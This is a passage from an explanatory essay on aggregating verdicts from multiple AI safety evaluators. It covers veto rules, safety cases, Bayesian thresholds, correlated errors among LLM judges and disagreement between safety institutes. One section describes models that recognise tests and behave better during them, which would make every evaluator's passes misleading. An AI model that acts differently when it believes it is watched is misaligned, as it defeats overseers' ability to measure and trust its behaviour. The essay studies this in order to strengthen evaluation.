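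When several evaluators test the same claim, their rates are repeated estimates of one quantity, and the lowest of several noisy estimates will usually be too low. Suppose a model handles 90% of scenarios safely and five evaluators each run eight scenarios of equal difficulty. There is a 64% chance that at least one will report a rate of 75% or less. Using the minimum is therefore safer across different requirements, each well measured, than across small tests of the same requirement.

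Gilda and Gilda also want every score to have an expiry date, perhaps after weeks for crowd ratings and months for a controlled study. After that date, the score's reliability drops to a minimum that means "uncertain, not disproved". Under a weakest-link rule, one expired pass can then lower the whole result until someone repeats the test. Expiry dates are riskier for fails, because a developer could wait for a fail to expire. It would be better to keep a fail in force until someone retests the repaired model, as SecureBio did after OpenAI replaced a variant that rarely refused dangerous requests.

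Gilda and Gilda re-ranked the 54 models on HELM Lite, a public leaderboard with ten tests, to show that the choice of rule matters. The top five by mean score and the top five by lowest score shared no models, and one model moved 21 places. But the leaderboard measured capability in areas such as mathematics, law and translation, so the result doesn't show that ranking by lowest score picks out safer models. The tests also use different scales. One of the low scores was 0.26 for translation, which was scored by overlap with a reference text, and even good translations score well below 1 on that measure. The lowest score can therefore come from the test with the harshest scoring, and C's 25% might be low for the same reason.

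*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) scores an AI agent overall by averaging its consistency, robustness and predictability, and treats safety separately as a hard constraint. If safety were included in the average, an agent that behaved safely 99% of the time and caused a catastrophe the other 1% could still get an excellent score.

A rule based on the worst finding also needs a way to record tests that were not properly carried out. Zhu and Chang (2026), in *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh*, propose a protocol with separate verdicts and no combined pass or fail. It withholds a verdict on any component that the system did not use enough for a fair test. In their simulation, the protocol withheld a verdict at the first check for 17 of the 72 combinations of component and operating condition. If an evaluator had recorded those 17 as "no fault found",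 a deployer looking for the worst result would have overlooked them.

### Safety cases

Industries such as oil, rail and defence have long had to deal with one bad finding among many good ones, and several use safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Its main claim rests on smaller claims, which may rest on smaller ones still, and the lowest claims rest on test results and other evidence.

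*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies a method called Assurance 2.0 to the claim that an AI model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. A doubt that might undermine a step in the argument is called a "defeater". Until someone resolves it, the claim it targets and every claim that depends on that one count as unsupported. If investigators refute the defeater, the claim stands again, but if they sustain it, the developer must change the system or the argument. They can also accept a doubt as a residual risk, but only after assessing how much harm it could do.

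C's fail would be a defeater for the claim that the model meets the requirement. The passes from A and B wouldn't refute that fail, because they don't explain why C saw failures. To refute it, someone would have to find a fault in C's scenarios or scoring.

Barrett and colleagues recommend looking for defeaters by a "dialectical method", in which the developer's team argues that the system is safe and challengers inside and outside the company try to break the argument. They mention a missile defence system in which an external review found a risk of inadvertent launch. They expect the two sides' biases to substantially correct each other. That may be optimistic for AI, where the developer usually has more staff and controls what the challengers can see. Someone also has to judge whether an explanation is good enough, and a developer in that role could explain away every failing result. The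 deployer should make that judgement itself and settle in advance what would count as a refutation.

Barrett and colleagues also tried to put a number on confidence in part of the case. The claim was that the developer could detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. It depended on seven uncertain components, made up of three claims with their evidence and four supporting assumptions. If all seven must hold and they are independent, 95% confidence in the whole requires

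0.95^(1/7) ≈ 99.3%

confidence in each. A more conservative method, which adds up the doubts, gave almost the same figure. A complete safety case would have many more components, and Barrett and colleagues suspect that such high confidence would be very hard to reach for claims about future events.

### How good evidence can hide bad

Quantifying confidence in a safety case can reintroduce averaging. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve such techniques for NASA, including some based on Bayesian networks, Dempster–Shafer theory and Jøsang's opinions. Where they could, they reproduced the inventors' examples and then varied them. They found implausible results for nine of the techniques. In six, good evidence could mask missing or unfavourable evidence.

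One of their examples has 21 hazards. With good evidence on all of them, the technique calculated support for the system's safety as 0.801. Graydon and Holloway then made the evidence for one hazard very weak, cutting its support from 0.8 to 0.05. Overall support fell only to 0.765, and the technique still rated the argument acceptable. But when they relabelled 19 of the other hazards as a single hazard, overall support dropped to 0.079, although neither the system nor the evidence about it had changed. A developer could exploit the same weakness by splitting a favourable report into many small claims until C's fail barely counted.

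Graydon and Holloway accept that a bad test result can have an innocent cause, such as a tester misreading the requirement. It can also be right to leave a real flaw unrepaired if the repair might introduce a worse one. But they insist that someone find the cause before deciding to overlook the result. They conclude that the techniques need further validation before anyone uses them to help decide whether to put a critical system into service.

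Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, reply that the techniques use one calculation for too many purposes. In Assurance 2.0, reviewers resolve the defeaters and check the logic before they calculate confidence. They would not accept the claim about the ruined hazard, so they would not go on to the calculation.

This is a good reply, but Bloomfield and Rushby concede most of the criticism when they acknowledge that their formulas are not very sensitive to one weak claim among many. With equal weights, 20 claims at 95% and one at 5% average 91%. The protection against a weak claim comes from the earlier review, which is a form of argued adjudication.

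They also no longer recommend general use of the two methods that Barrett and colleagues tried, because both give very low confidence for any large argument. Their replacement depends on how the claims are related. They multiply the doubts when two independent kinds of evidence support the same claim, so doubts of 5% and 10% become 0.5%. They warn that this result relies on independence. Two sources with 49% confidence each combine to 74% if they are independent, but without that assumption the figure could be anywhere from 49% to 98%. For the seven-day shutdown, each step depends on the one before, so they multiply the confidences, as one of the older methods did. Confidences of 48%, 81% and 56% for the three steps still give only about 22%.

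Practitioners seem unconvinced by numerical methods. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* cites interviews with 19 practitioners, only one of whom had a positive opinion of such methods. Bloomfield and Rushby answer that words can mislead too, and give the example of "fair chance", a phrase people interpreted differently before the Bay of Pigs invasion.

In *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026) carry subjective-logic opinions through an entire safety case and add opinions about whether each step of reasoning is valid. They multiply the opinions when several claims must all be true, so one weak claim lowers confidence in the combination. They fuse the opinions when several sources address the same claim. If a deployer combined A, B and C at that step with cumulative fusion, C's fail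 would again almost disappear.

### What a veto costs

A veto protects against unsafe models at the price of rejecting safe ones, and that price rises with the number of evaluators. If five evaluators with the example's error rates (10% for safe models, 30% for unsafe ones) err independently, a safe model gets at least one fail with probability

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

and an unsafe model gets five passes with probability

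0.3⁵ ≈ 0.24%

The deployer could require more than one fail before rejecting a model:

| Fails needed to block, out of five | Safe models blocked | Unsafe models approved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (veto) | 41% | 0.24% |
| 2 | 8% | 3.1% |
| 3 (majority) | 0.9% | 16% |

If all five evaluators ran the same test and always agreed, any of these rules would give the same figures as a single evaluator, 10% and 30%.

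A veto also gives developers a reason to invite fewer evaluators, because a safe model's chance of being failed rises from 10% with one evaluator to 65% with ten. A single dishonest evaluator could block any model unless the deployer checks whether a fail is credible.

Checking fails can help far more than requiring a second one. Suppose the deployer reviews the transcripts behind every fail and throws out 80% of the false fails and 5% of the true ones. Each evaluator then effectively fails 2% of safe models and 66.5% of unsafe ones. If there are five evaluators and any fail that survives review blocks the model, the deployer blocks 10% of safe models and approves 0.4% of unsafe ones. Requiring two fails without review blocks about as many safe models but approves seven times as many unsafe ones. This example shows why argued adjudication can be worth the effort, though the review rates are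 invented and the advantage would shrink if reviewers found it hard to tell true fails from false ones.

### When Bayes' rule amounts to a veto

A Bayesian deployer doesn't need a separate rule for bad findings. It calculates the odds that the model is safe and compares them with the losses from each kind of mistake. Let *L* be the number of times worse it is to deploy an unsafe model than to reject a safe one. Counting the loss from rejecting a safe model as 1, the expected losses are

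deploying: *L* × (probability that the model is unsafe)

rejecting: 1 × (probability that the model is safe)

Deploying has the lower expected loss when the odds that the model is safe exceed *L*. If *L* is 20, the deployer needs odds above 20 to 1, a probability of just over 95%.

With even prior odds and independent evaluators, each pass multiplies the odds by 3 and each fail divides them by 7. Three passes give 27 to 1, while two passes and a fail give 9 to 7. For any *L* from 9/7 up to 27, the Bayesian deployer therefore acts exactly as a veto would, accepting a model with three passes and rejecting it after a single fail. With a lower *L*, the deployer would tolerate one fail, and with a higher *L*, it would reject the model even after three passes.

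A veto and the Bayesian standard stop agreeing as the number of evaluators grows. If *L* is 100, the deployer needs at least five passes, which give odds of 243 to 1. With five or six evaluators, one fail blocks the model. With seven, six passes and a fail leave odds of 104 to 1, so the deployer should go ahead, and with ten it should tolerate two fails. Each added evaluator makes a veto stricter without changing the Bayesian standard.

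Under Bayes' rule, one fail is enough to reject a model in two situations, however many passes there are. In the first, a safe model could not have produced the fail. For example, if the requirement is that the model never reveals a certain recipe, and reviewers confirm that it did, the fail has a likelihood ratio of zero, and no number of passes can raise the odds that the model is safe. In the second, the evaluators who passed the model were bound to agree, as when B copied A, so one independent fail leaves the odds at 3 to 7. Any deployer that considers deploying an unsafe model at least as bad as rejecting a safe one should then reject the model.

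The hard part is choosing *L*. A deployer that counts only its own losses will set it too low, because customers and strangers may suffer much of the harm. Bloomfield and Rushby give a formula that helps to show how much the worst outcomes matter:

overall risk = confidence × (risk if the argument is right) + (1 − confidence) × (risk if it is wrong)

Suppose a deployer is 99% confident in its safety argument, and the expected harm is 1 unit if the argument is right and 1,000 if it is wrong. The overall expected harm is about 11 units, and 10 of them come from the 1% chance of being wrong. When the harm could be that large, a deployer that can't estimate error rates well enough to tell 99% from 99.9% has good reason to prefer a veto.

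The deployer can also investigate before it decides. Suppose *L* is 5. At odds of 9 to 7, the deployer should reject the model for now, but there is a 56% chance that the model is safe. If it discovers that C graded harmless answers as harmful and discards C's report, the two independent passes give odds of 9 to 1, and it should deploy. If *L* is 10, those odds are still too low. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether refuting a doubt should only restore the earlier confidence or increase it. Here, discarding C's report only restores it. But if C then corrects its grading, reruns the test and passes the model, the deployer has a third independent pass, and the odds rise to 27 to 1.

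## How much independent information several evaluators supply

In the running example, three passes take even odds to 27 to 1 if the evaluators err independently, but only to 3 to 1 if two of them just repeat the first. Most real groups of evaluators fall somewhere in between. Anyone combining reports needs to know where in that range the group falls, whether they multiply likelihood ratios, add up scenarios or count fails.

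### The effective number of evaluators

Suppose *n* evaluators estimate the same quantity, such as the share of scenarios a model handles safely. Each estimate has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two evaluators have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is the sum of *n* variances and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances, divided by *n*²:

[*n*σ² + *n*(*n* − 1)ρσ²] / *n*² = (σ²/*n*) × [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

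An average of *m* independent evaluators would have variance σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of evaluators:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

As *n* grows, this number approaches 1/ρ and never passes it.

| Correlation | 3 evaluators | 9 evaluators | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2 |

The result for dependent experts comes from Clemen and Winkler's *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985). They focused particularly on jointly normal errors and found that the upper limits on precision and value "tend to be remarkably low". *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (1991) calls their result surprising and offers an intuition for it. Survey statisticians use the same formula when they interview people in clusters, because neighbours tend to give similar answers.

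In the running example, the probability *c* that B simply repeats A is also the correlation between their verdicts, both among safe models and among unsafe ones. If *c* is 50%, A and B together count as 1.33 independent evaluators. One pass has a likelihood ratio of 3, so two passes have a ratio of about 3^1.33 ≈ 4.3, close to the exact answer of 4.4.

This shortcut is inaccurate for larger groups. Suppose there is a 50% chance that nine evaluators all repeat one verdict, and otherwise they err independently. Their effective number is 1.8, so the shortcut gives nine passes a likelihood ratio of 3^1.8 ≈ 7.2, but the exact ratio is 4.3. The effective number describes how precise an average is, so it can mislead a deployer who wants to know how often all the evaluators are wrong at once.

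### Panels of automated judges

Automated judges are the easiest evaluators to study because researchers can give many of them the same questions. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine language models from seven families whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct.

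The individual judges were wrong on 28% to 36% of the pairs. The correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.391, so the effective number was

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

and even an unlimited panel of such judges would be worth only 2.56. The first five judges already supplied 1.96.

If the judges had erred independently, a majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time. It was right 72.0% of the time, about the same as the best single judge, at 71.8%. On two related datasets, the best judge beat the vote by 84.2% to 77.7% and by 91.2% to 88.7%. All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9% of them, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

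Better ways of combining the judges' verdicts barely helped. Kohli tried weighting the judges by their accuracy and using the Dawid–Skene method, which infers the judges' error rates from their disagreements. Across four datasets, these two methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the actual accuracy and the accuracy expected if the judges' errors were independent. A third method, which used the correlations between judges, closed 21% of the gap on one dataset but did worse than a majority vote on another.

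Choosing judges from different developers also didn't help much. The error correlation was about 0.44 for two judges from the same developer and 0.39 on average for judges from different ones. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46.

Some of these shared errors may not be real mistakes, because people also disagreed about the answers. All nine judges disagreed with the human answer on 51 pairs, but on 22 of those, the human answer had won less than half of the hundred votes. Human disagreement can't fully explain the shared errors, because the effective number was still only 2.67 on pairs where at least 80% of the people agreed, and 1.99 on a different task with fixed correct answers.

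In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) found much the same dependence in a larger panel. They combined seven models with three prompts to make 21 judge configurations, which checked statements about 12,726 products. The error correlation was 0.53 between configurations from the same model family and 0.34 between configurations from different families. The overall average was 0.36, which made the 21 configurations equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes.

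Unlike Kohli's panel, this one beat all its members. Its majority vote was right about 95% of the time, against 92% for the best configuration. The comparison may be biased toward the panel, because Scarinci and colleagues accepted the original label without human review whenever the panel agreed with it, as it did for 89% of the products. Still, 2.6 votes can plausibly be better than one. Three models with one prompt each also did better than one model with three prompts (91.8% against 89.9%), so varying the model helped more than varying the prompt.

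Evaluators' results can also be correlated just because the evaluators use the same test items. Sokolov, Giudici and Kolesnikov (2026), in *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores*, scored two credit-risk models on the same 300 loan records and multiplied the scores. The two scores had a correlation of 0.71, since an unusually easy sample of records raises both. The correct 95% interval for the combined score ran from 0.787 to 0.867. Ignoring the covariance gave an interval of 0.796 to 0.857, which is 23.6% too narrow. If the pass mark were 0.79, ignoring the covariance would lead to a pass when the result is inconclusive.

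The effect was smaller, at 11.0%, in their simulation of two checks on an AI agent, one before each action and one after. For some other scores, whose components were negatively correlated, ignoring the covariance made the interval slightly too wide, by nearly 5% in one case.

### Programs that fail on the same inputs

Software engineers ran into this problem decades earlier. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately and the system follows the majority of the outputs. The method should be very reliable if the programs fail independently. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) describes how interest in the method has revived because language models make extra versions easier to produce.

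The classic test is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They all worked from the same carefully checked specification and were told not to discuss the project. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a reference program.

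Six of the 27 versions never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as expected if they failed independently. On two inputs, eight versions failed together.

About half the faults appeared in more than one version. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which goes wrong when the computer rounds the numbers. More than one programmer missed one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line. The common faults that Knight and Leveson had found by then all involved versions from both universities, so being taught at the same university doesn't explain them. Experience didn't prevent them either, since the version by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others.

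Knight and Leveson tested one fairly small program. They concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the independence assumption predicts, not that it never works.

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had published an explanation in 1985 that requires no shared code, and Ghanem and Al-Bander draw on it in their work on AI audits. Some inputs are harder than others. Let *h* be the chance that a randomly chosen programmer's version fails on a given input. Two versions fail independently on any one input, with probability *h*², but averaged over all inputs the chance that both fail is

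(average of *h*)² + (variance of *h*)

This exceeds the independent figure unless every input is equally hard.

The same reasoning applies to evaluators looking for dangers. In the running example, each evaluator passes 30% of unsafe models. Suppose half of unsafe models have an obvious flaw that each evaluator misses 10% of the time, and the other half have a subtle flaw that each misses 50% of the time. The average is still 30%, but even if the evaluators share nothing, two both pass an unsafe model 13% of the time instead of 9%, and three all pass it 6.3% of the time instead of 2.7%.

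Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model in 1989 to software versions built by different methods, which may find different inputs hard. If a second kind of evaluator misses the obvious flaws 50% of the time and the subtle ones 10% of the time, one evaluator of each kind will both pass an unsafe AI model 5% of the time, which is less often than if their misses were independent. A deployer should therefore look for evaluators with different weaknesses, even if the new ones are no better on average.

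Kohli concluded that difficulty explains only 7% of the gap in accuracy, or 14% with finer categories, but measured difficulty by how much people disagreed. This measure treats sentences that are easy for people but hard for language models as easy, so difficulty in Eckhardt and Lee's sense could explain much more of the gap.

### When a second argument adds little

Engineers sometimes support a safety claim with two separate arguments, or "legs", such as one from testing and one from mathematical verification. Bloomfield and Littlewood, in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, examined how such diversity might increase confidence. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* suggests that diverse sub-arguments might also help with AI, but leaves the question for further study.

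In *The use of multilegged arguments to increase confidence in safety claims*, Littlewood and Wright (2007) built a probability model of an argument with a testing leg and a verification leg. In one plausible case, adding the second leg cut the remaining doubt to a third. In others, adding a second leg that entirely supported the claim lowered confidence in it. They took no position on whether this happens with real systems.

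A second evaluation adds less when both evaluations depend on the same doubtful assumption. Suppose evaluators A and B use the same software, and there is a 10% chance that it is broken and passes every model. If it works, they err independently at the usual rates. Starting from a 50% probability that the model is safe, A's pass raises the probability to 71%, and B's raises it to 82%. If the software were certain to work, two passes would raise it to 90%.

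When tests are stricter, a second pass can lower confidence that the model is safe. Suppose that working software passes only 50% of safe models and 5% of unsafe ones. The first pass raises the probability of safety to 79%, and the second reduces it to 76%. Two passes in a row are unusual on such a strict test even when the model is safe, so they suggest that the software is broken. The probability of broken software rises from 10% to 29% after the first pass and 47% after the second. A deployer who sees a run of perfect results from very strict tests should check the software before relying on the results.

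### Whether shared errors set a floor

More evaluators may or may not remove the risk that everyone misses the same danger. In Ghanem and Al-Bander's common-shock model, borrowed from reliability engineering, there is a probability γ that something shared makes every evaluator miss a fault. Otherwise, each misses it independently with probability *q*. The chance that *k* evaluators all miss it is

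γ + (1 − γ)*q*^*k*

The second term shrinks towards zero as evaluators join, but γ remains as a floor. If several shared components can each cause a common miss, then

γ = 1 − (1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂)…

with one factor for each component, so removing any of them lowers the floor.

In a numerical example, Ghanem and Al-Bander assumed that each evaluator misses 10% of faults. They rounded the effective number for Kohli's panel to 2, which gives a correlation of 0.44. These values give a floor of 4.6%, so nearly half of each evaluator's misses are common-cause errors. Kohli's own correlation of 0.391 would give a floor of 4.2%. Under the engineering standard IEC 61508, the expected common-cause share for diverse electronic equipment is roughly 0.5% to 5%.

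Taiko Toeda, who replicated their calculations, objected that the same data fit a model with no floor. Ghanem and Al-Bander accept the objection and report a comparison of the two models. In the model with no floor, each fault has its own probability of being missed, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model, and these probabilities follow a Beta distribution. Both models have the same miss rate and the same correlation between pairs.

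| Evaluators | All miss, common shock | All miss, difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00% | 10.00% |
| 2 | 4.94% | 4.94% |
| 3 | 4.65% | 3.20% |
| 9 | 4.64% | 0.94% |

With a hundred evaluators, the figure would still be about 4.6% under the common-shock model but would fall to about 0.06% under the difficulty model. No amount of data on pairs of evaluators can distinguish the two models.

The difference can change a decision. Suppose safe models always pass, the prior odds are even and unsafe models pass at the rates in the table. Nine passes then give odds of safety of about 22 to 1 under the common-shock model and 106 to 1 under the difficulty model. A deployer that considers deploying an unsafe model 50 times worse than rejecting a safe one would reject the model in the first case and approve it in the second.

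The 4.6% is therefore the highest floor that the pairwise figures allow, and the real one may be lower. Ghanem and Al-Bander still expect the floor to be above zero when evaluators share a model, because an attack that works on a whole model family would fool every evaluator that relies on that family. To measure the floor, someone would have to plant known faults and record how often three or more evaluators all miss them.

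Telling 4.65% from 3.20% with three evaluators would require roughly a thousand faults. A model with a floor of 1% predicts 3.33% for three evaluators, and telling that from 3.20% would require more than a hundred thousand faults. The models would be easier to tell apart with larger groups of evaluators.

### When the tested model causes the error

All the evaluators test the same model. If it recognises tests and behaves better during them, their results will all be biased in the same direction, even if they have no software, staff or scenarios in common. Training that rewards good behaviour mostly on test-like prompts could produce a model that behaves well mostly on such prompts, even if it has no plan to deceive anyone.

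Models can recognise many tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish test transcripts from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Leading models have improved a great deal since then. A model that recognises a test won't necessarily behave differently, but Transluce found that models answer people from AI laboratories a little more cautiously, which suggests that apparent context can affect behaviour. Neither result shows how often an unsafe model would pass because it recognised the test.

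Even a small chance that an unsafe model recognises tests limits how much evidence passes can provide. Suppose 5% of unsafe models recognise every test and pass it, while the rest pass each evaluator 30% of the time. Three passes from otherwise independent evaluators then have a likelihood ratio of 9.6 instead of 27. The ratio peaks at 11.4 with four passes and then falls, for the same reason as with the broken software. Safe models occasionally fail by mistake, so a long perfect record increasingly suggests a model that recognises the tests.

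Test recognition only slightly weakens a fail as evidence, because a model that hides its faults from every evaluator would not have failed. In this example, the fail's likelihood ratio is 1/6.65, compared with 1/7 without test recognition. This gives the deployer another reason to take C's fail more seriously than one more pass.

More tests of the same kind won't solve the problem. Evaluators need tests that the model can't distinguish from ordinary use, such as tasks copied from real work, or evidence that doesn't come from tests, such as records of how the model behaves with customers. The developer's own evaluators may be able to examine these records when outside evaluators can't.

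### From judges to organisations

Kohli's figure of about two votes should not be applied directly to nine organisations, because the nine judges answered the same questions with the same prompt, whereas organisations usually write some of their own scenarios and have people check at least some results. Kohli estimated that panels of ten people would count as 4.0 to 5.8 votes on the same tasks, though this assumes the people are interchangeable. Ghanem and Al-Bander likewise call the inference from judges to audits "indicative, not established".

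Kohli counted mistakes on single items, but a deployer needs to know about wrong verdicts on whole models. Evaluators who misgrade the same few answers may still reach the right verdict if they are too strict about as often as too lenient. But if their shared mistakes all favour the model, they can reach the wrong verdict, and a larger test will only make it look more certain.

Deployers rarely have enough past results to measure the correlation between organisations' verdicts, but they can look for shared causes. Ghanem and Al-Bander list the components of an AI auditor that may overlap with the system it audits, including model family, tools, safeguards and hosting. Deployers can check for the same kinds of overlap between evaluators.

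| What evaluators may share | Error it can spread | What the deployer can ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Test software | A bug skips or misreads failures | Name, version and settings during the test |
| Judge model | Everyone misgrades the same kind of answer | Judge, prompt and comparison with human grades |
| Test items | Everyone overlooks the same danger | Sources of the scenarios and any overlap |
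| Access | Nobody sees the part where the fault lies | Model variant, safeguards and available records |
| Staff | People with the same training try the same attacks | Who designed the tests and where they worked before |

The names and version numbers of an auditor's components aren't enough to show what was running. Ghanem and Al-Bander mention a safeguard package that shipped with most of its rules silently switched off, so they want a record of what was running during the audit. They also give an auditor little credit for independence if it won't disclose its components, on the principle that "unknown is not independent". A deployer could likewise assume that A and B share software until they show otherwise.

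Such a list doesn't give a value for ρ, and nobody yet has good estimates of how much each shared component adds. But a rough range may be enough. If the correlation between A's and B's verdicts is between 0.2 and 0.8, the probability that the model is safe once C's fail is counted is between 33% and 47%. That is below 50% throughout the range, so a deployer that considers deploying an unsafe model at least as bad as rejecting a safe one should reject the model for now.

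The formula also helps a deployer decide which evaluator to hire next. Three evaluators whose errors have a correlation of 0.4 are worth 1.67 independent ones. Adding a fourth of the same kind would raise that to 1.82. Adding an equally skilled evaluator whose errors are unrelated to theirs would raise it to 2.67, if the deployer weights the results accordingly, so it would be worth paying several times as much for that evaluator.

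## Whether reliability can be learned from disagreement

The calculations so far have mostly assumed that each evaluator's error rates are known. A deployer who does not know them may still have records of several evaluators judging the same items, and the pattern of agreement and disagreement gives some information about who is right. How much information it gives depends on why the evaluators disagree.

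### How far apart evaluators are

Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, had AI agents handle 2,160 simulated customer-service conversations for an airline and a shop, then scored each one in four ways. Native scoring compared the final database with a stored correct answer. A language model judged the transcript twice, once without the company's policy and once with it. A rule-based check tested only whether the task required a change to the database and whether the agent made one.

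When the judge graded the same conversation twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with native scoring only 56.2% of the time. Of the 1,007 conversations that failed native scoring, the judge passed 929. Two people labelled 120 of the conversations and found 11 in which the agent had made a change it should have refused to make, such as cancelling a booking against the airline's rules. The judge passed all 11, with or without the policy in its prompt, while native scoring and the simple check caught them all. A much stronger judge passed six of the 11 without the policy. With the policy, it caught all 11 but also failed 40 of the 55 conversations that people considered fully correct.

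*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) found that the choice of judge can change which model looks safest. Afrasyab cut the second half of the user's last message from 50 medical conversations and checked whether four models acknowledged the gap or answered confidently anyway. The same four models then served as judges. GPT-5.5 rated 86% of its own responses appropriate, while Gemini 3.5 Flash rated only 64% of them appropriate. GPT-5.5 ranked second of the four when it was the only judge and third when the whole panel judged. Judges somewhat favoured models from their own company, even after an adjustment for each judge's general leniency.

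*aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) ran 46 tests in nine areas on more than 120 models, and two general-purpose automated judges agreed almost perfectly on the scores for each area. But two judges can agree on an average score while disagreeing about many individual items, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel out.

### Why organisations disagree

Sometimes evaluators disagree because of a plain error. In late 2024, government institutes from the US, the UK and Singapore all tested Llama 3.1 405B. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that on a set of school maths problems, the model scored 89.9% in Singapore's test and about 95% and 96% in the other two. The teams shared their code and logs and found that they had set different limits on answer length and extracted the final answers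 differently. After the correction, the score in Singapore's test was 96.2%.

The same three teams also disagreed on a reading test, although none of them had made a mistake. The UK team reported a score of 73.3, Singapore 77.5 and the US 82.7. The US team had put more work into its prompts and had let the model reason step by step. If the deployer wants to know what the model can do, the US score is the most informative of the three. But it's also the furthest from the others, so a method that treats agreement as a sign of reliability would rate the US team as less reliable.

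Extra testing effort doesn't always help much. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the institutes' third joint exercise, which included cybersecurity tests of two models. Doubling the token budget from 2.5 million to 5 million barely improved the results, and the choice of benchmark affected them more than any setting the teams varied.

Another part of that exercise gave agents tasks involving fraud and leaks of private information, in nine languages. Depending on the language, one automated judge disagreed with human graders on 15% to 36% of tasks and another on 23% to 41%. Some disagreements came from different thresholds. When an agent started on a malicious task and then paused to ask a question, the human graders failed it for partial compliance, while some judges passed it because the harm was incomplete. Other tasks had no agreed answer,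 such as whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without anonymising it. The judges also made straightforward mistakes, such as classing a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless.

In 2025, OpenAI also tested two of Anthropic's Claude models, and Anthropic tested four of OpenAI's. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that none of the models seemed seriously misaligned, though GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini cooperated with misuse more readily than o3 did. eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other's AI* notes that OpenAI described the tests as a search for undesirable tendencies, not as full threat models. A finding that a model isn't seriously misaligned wouldn't contradict a report that it poses a serious biological risk, because the two address different questions. The AI Track's *OpenAI and Anthropic Cross-Evaluate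 AI Models for Safety, Alignment, and Misuse Resistance* reports that mistakes by an automated grader also added noise to OpenAI's results on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards.

Sometimes evaluators work together from the start, as the US and UK institutes did in the tests that NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* describes. That can prevent needless conflict, but a deployer with one joint report can't see how often the two teams would have disagreed.

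Of these causes of disagreement, only error counts against an evaluator's reliability. The statistical methods below use only the verdicts, so they treat every disagreement as an evaluator's error.

### Dawid and Skene's method

In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate error rates when nobody knows the right answers. They were thinking of doctors who record different things about the same patient. Their method assumes that each evaluator has fixed error rates and that the evaluators err independently. In the usual version, the analyst

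1. takes the majority verdict on each item as a provisional answer,
2. counts how often each evaluator departs from those answers, separately for safe and unsafe items,
3. puts these error rates into Bayes' rule to get a new probability that each item is safe, and
4. repeats the second and third steps with the new probabilities until the numbers settle.

An evaluator who often sides with other reliable evaluators gains weight in each round.

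With three evaluators and yes-or-no verdicts, simple algebra gives much the same result. Suppose A, B and C have each judged the same large set of responses, and each is equally accurate on safe and unsafe ones. Two evaluators with accuracies *p* and *q* agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

This rearranges to

2 × agreement − 1 = (2*p* − 1)(2*q* − 1)

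Call 2*p* − 1 an evaluator's edge. It is 0 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who is always right. If A and B agree on 82% of the items, their edges multiply to 0.64. If C agrees with each of them on 66%, C's edge times either of theirs is 0.32. Then

(A's edge)² = 0.64 × 0.32 / 0.32 = 0.64

(C's edge)² = 0.32 × 0.32 / 0.64 = 0.16

Without using any correct answers, the calculation therefore gives A and B an edge of 0.8 each and C an edge of 0.4, or accuracies of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.7.

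Accuracies of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 would produce the same agreement rates, so the deployer must also assume that the evaluators are mostly better than guessing. The estimates also need a lot of data. With only 100 items, chance could raise the observed agreement between A and C from 66% to 75%, which would raise A's estimated accuracy from 0.9 to 1.0.

In the running example, the deployer has one verdict on one model from each evaluator, and the evaluators may have used different scenarios. The deployer can't use the method until A, B and C have graded a common set of transcripts, which it could ask them to do.

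### When agreement comes from copying

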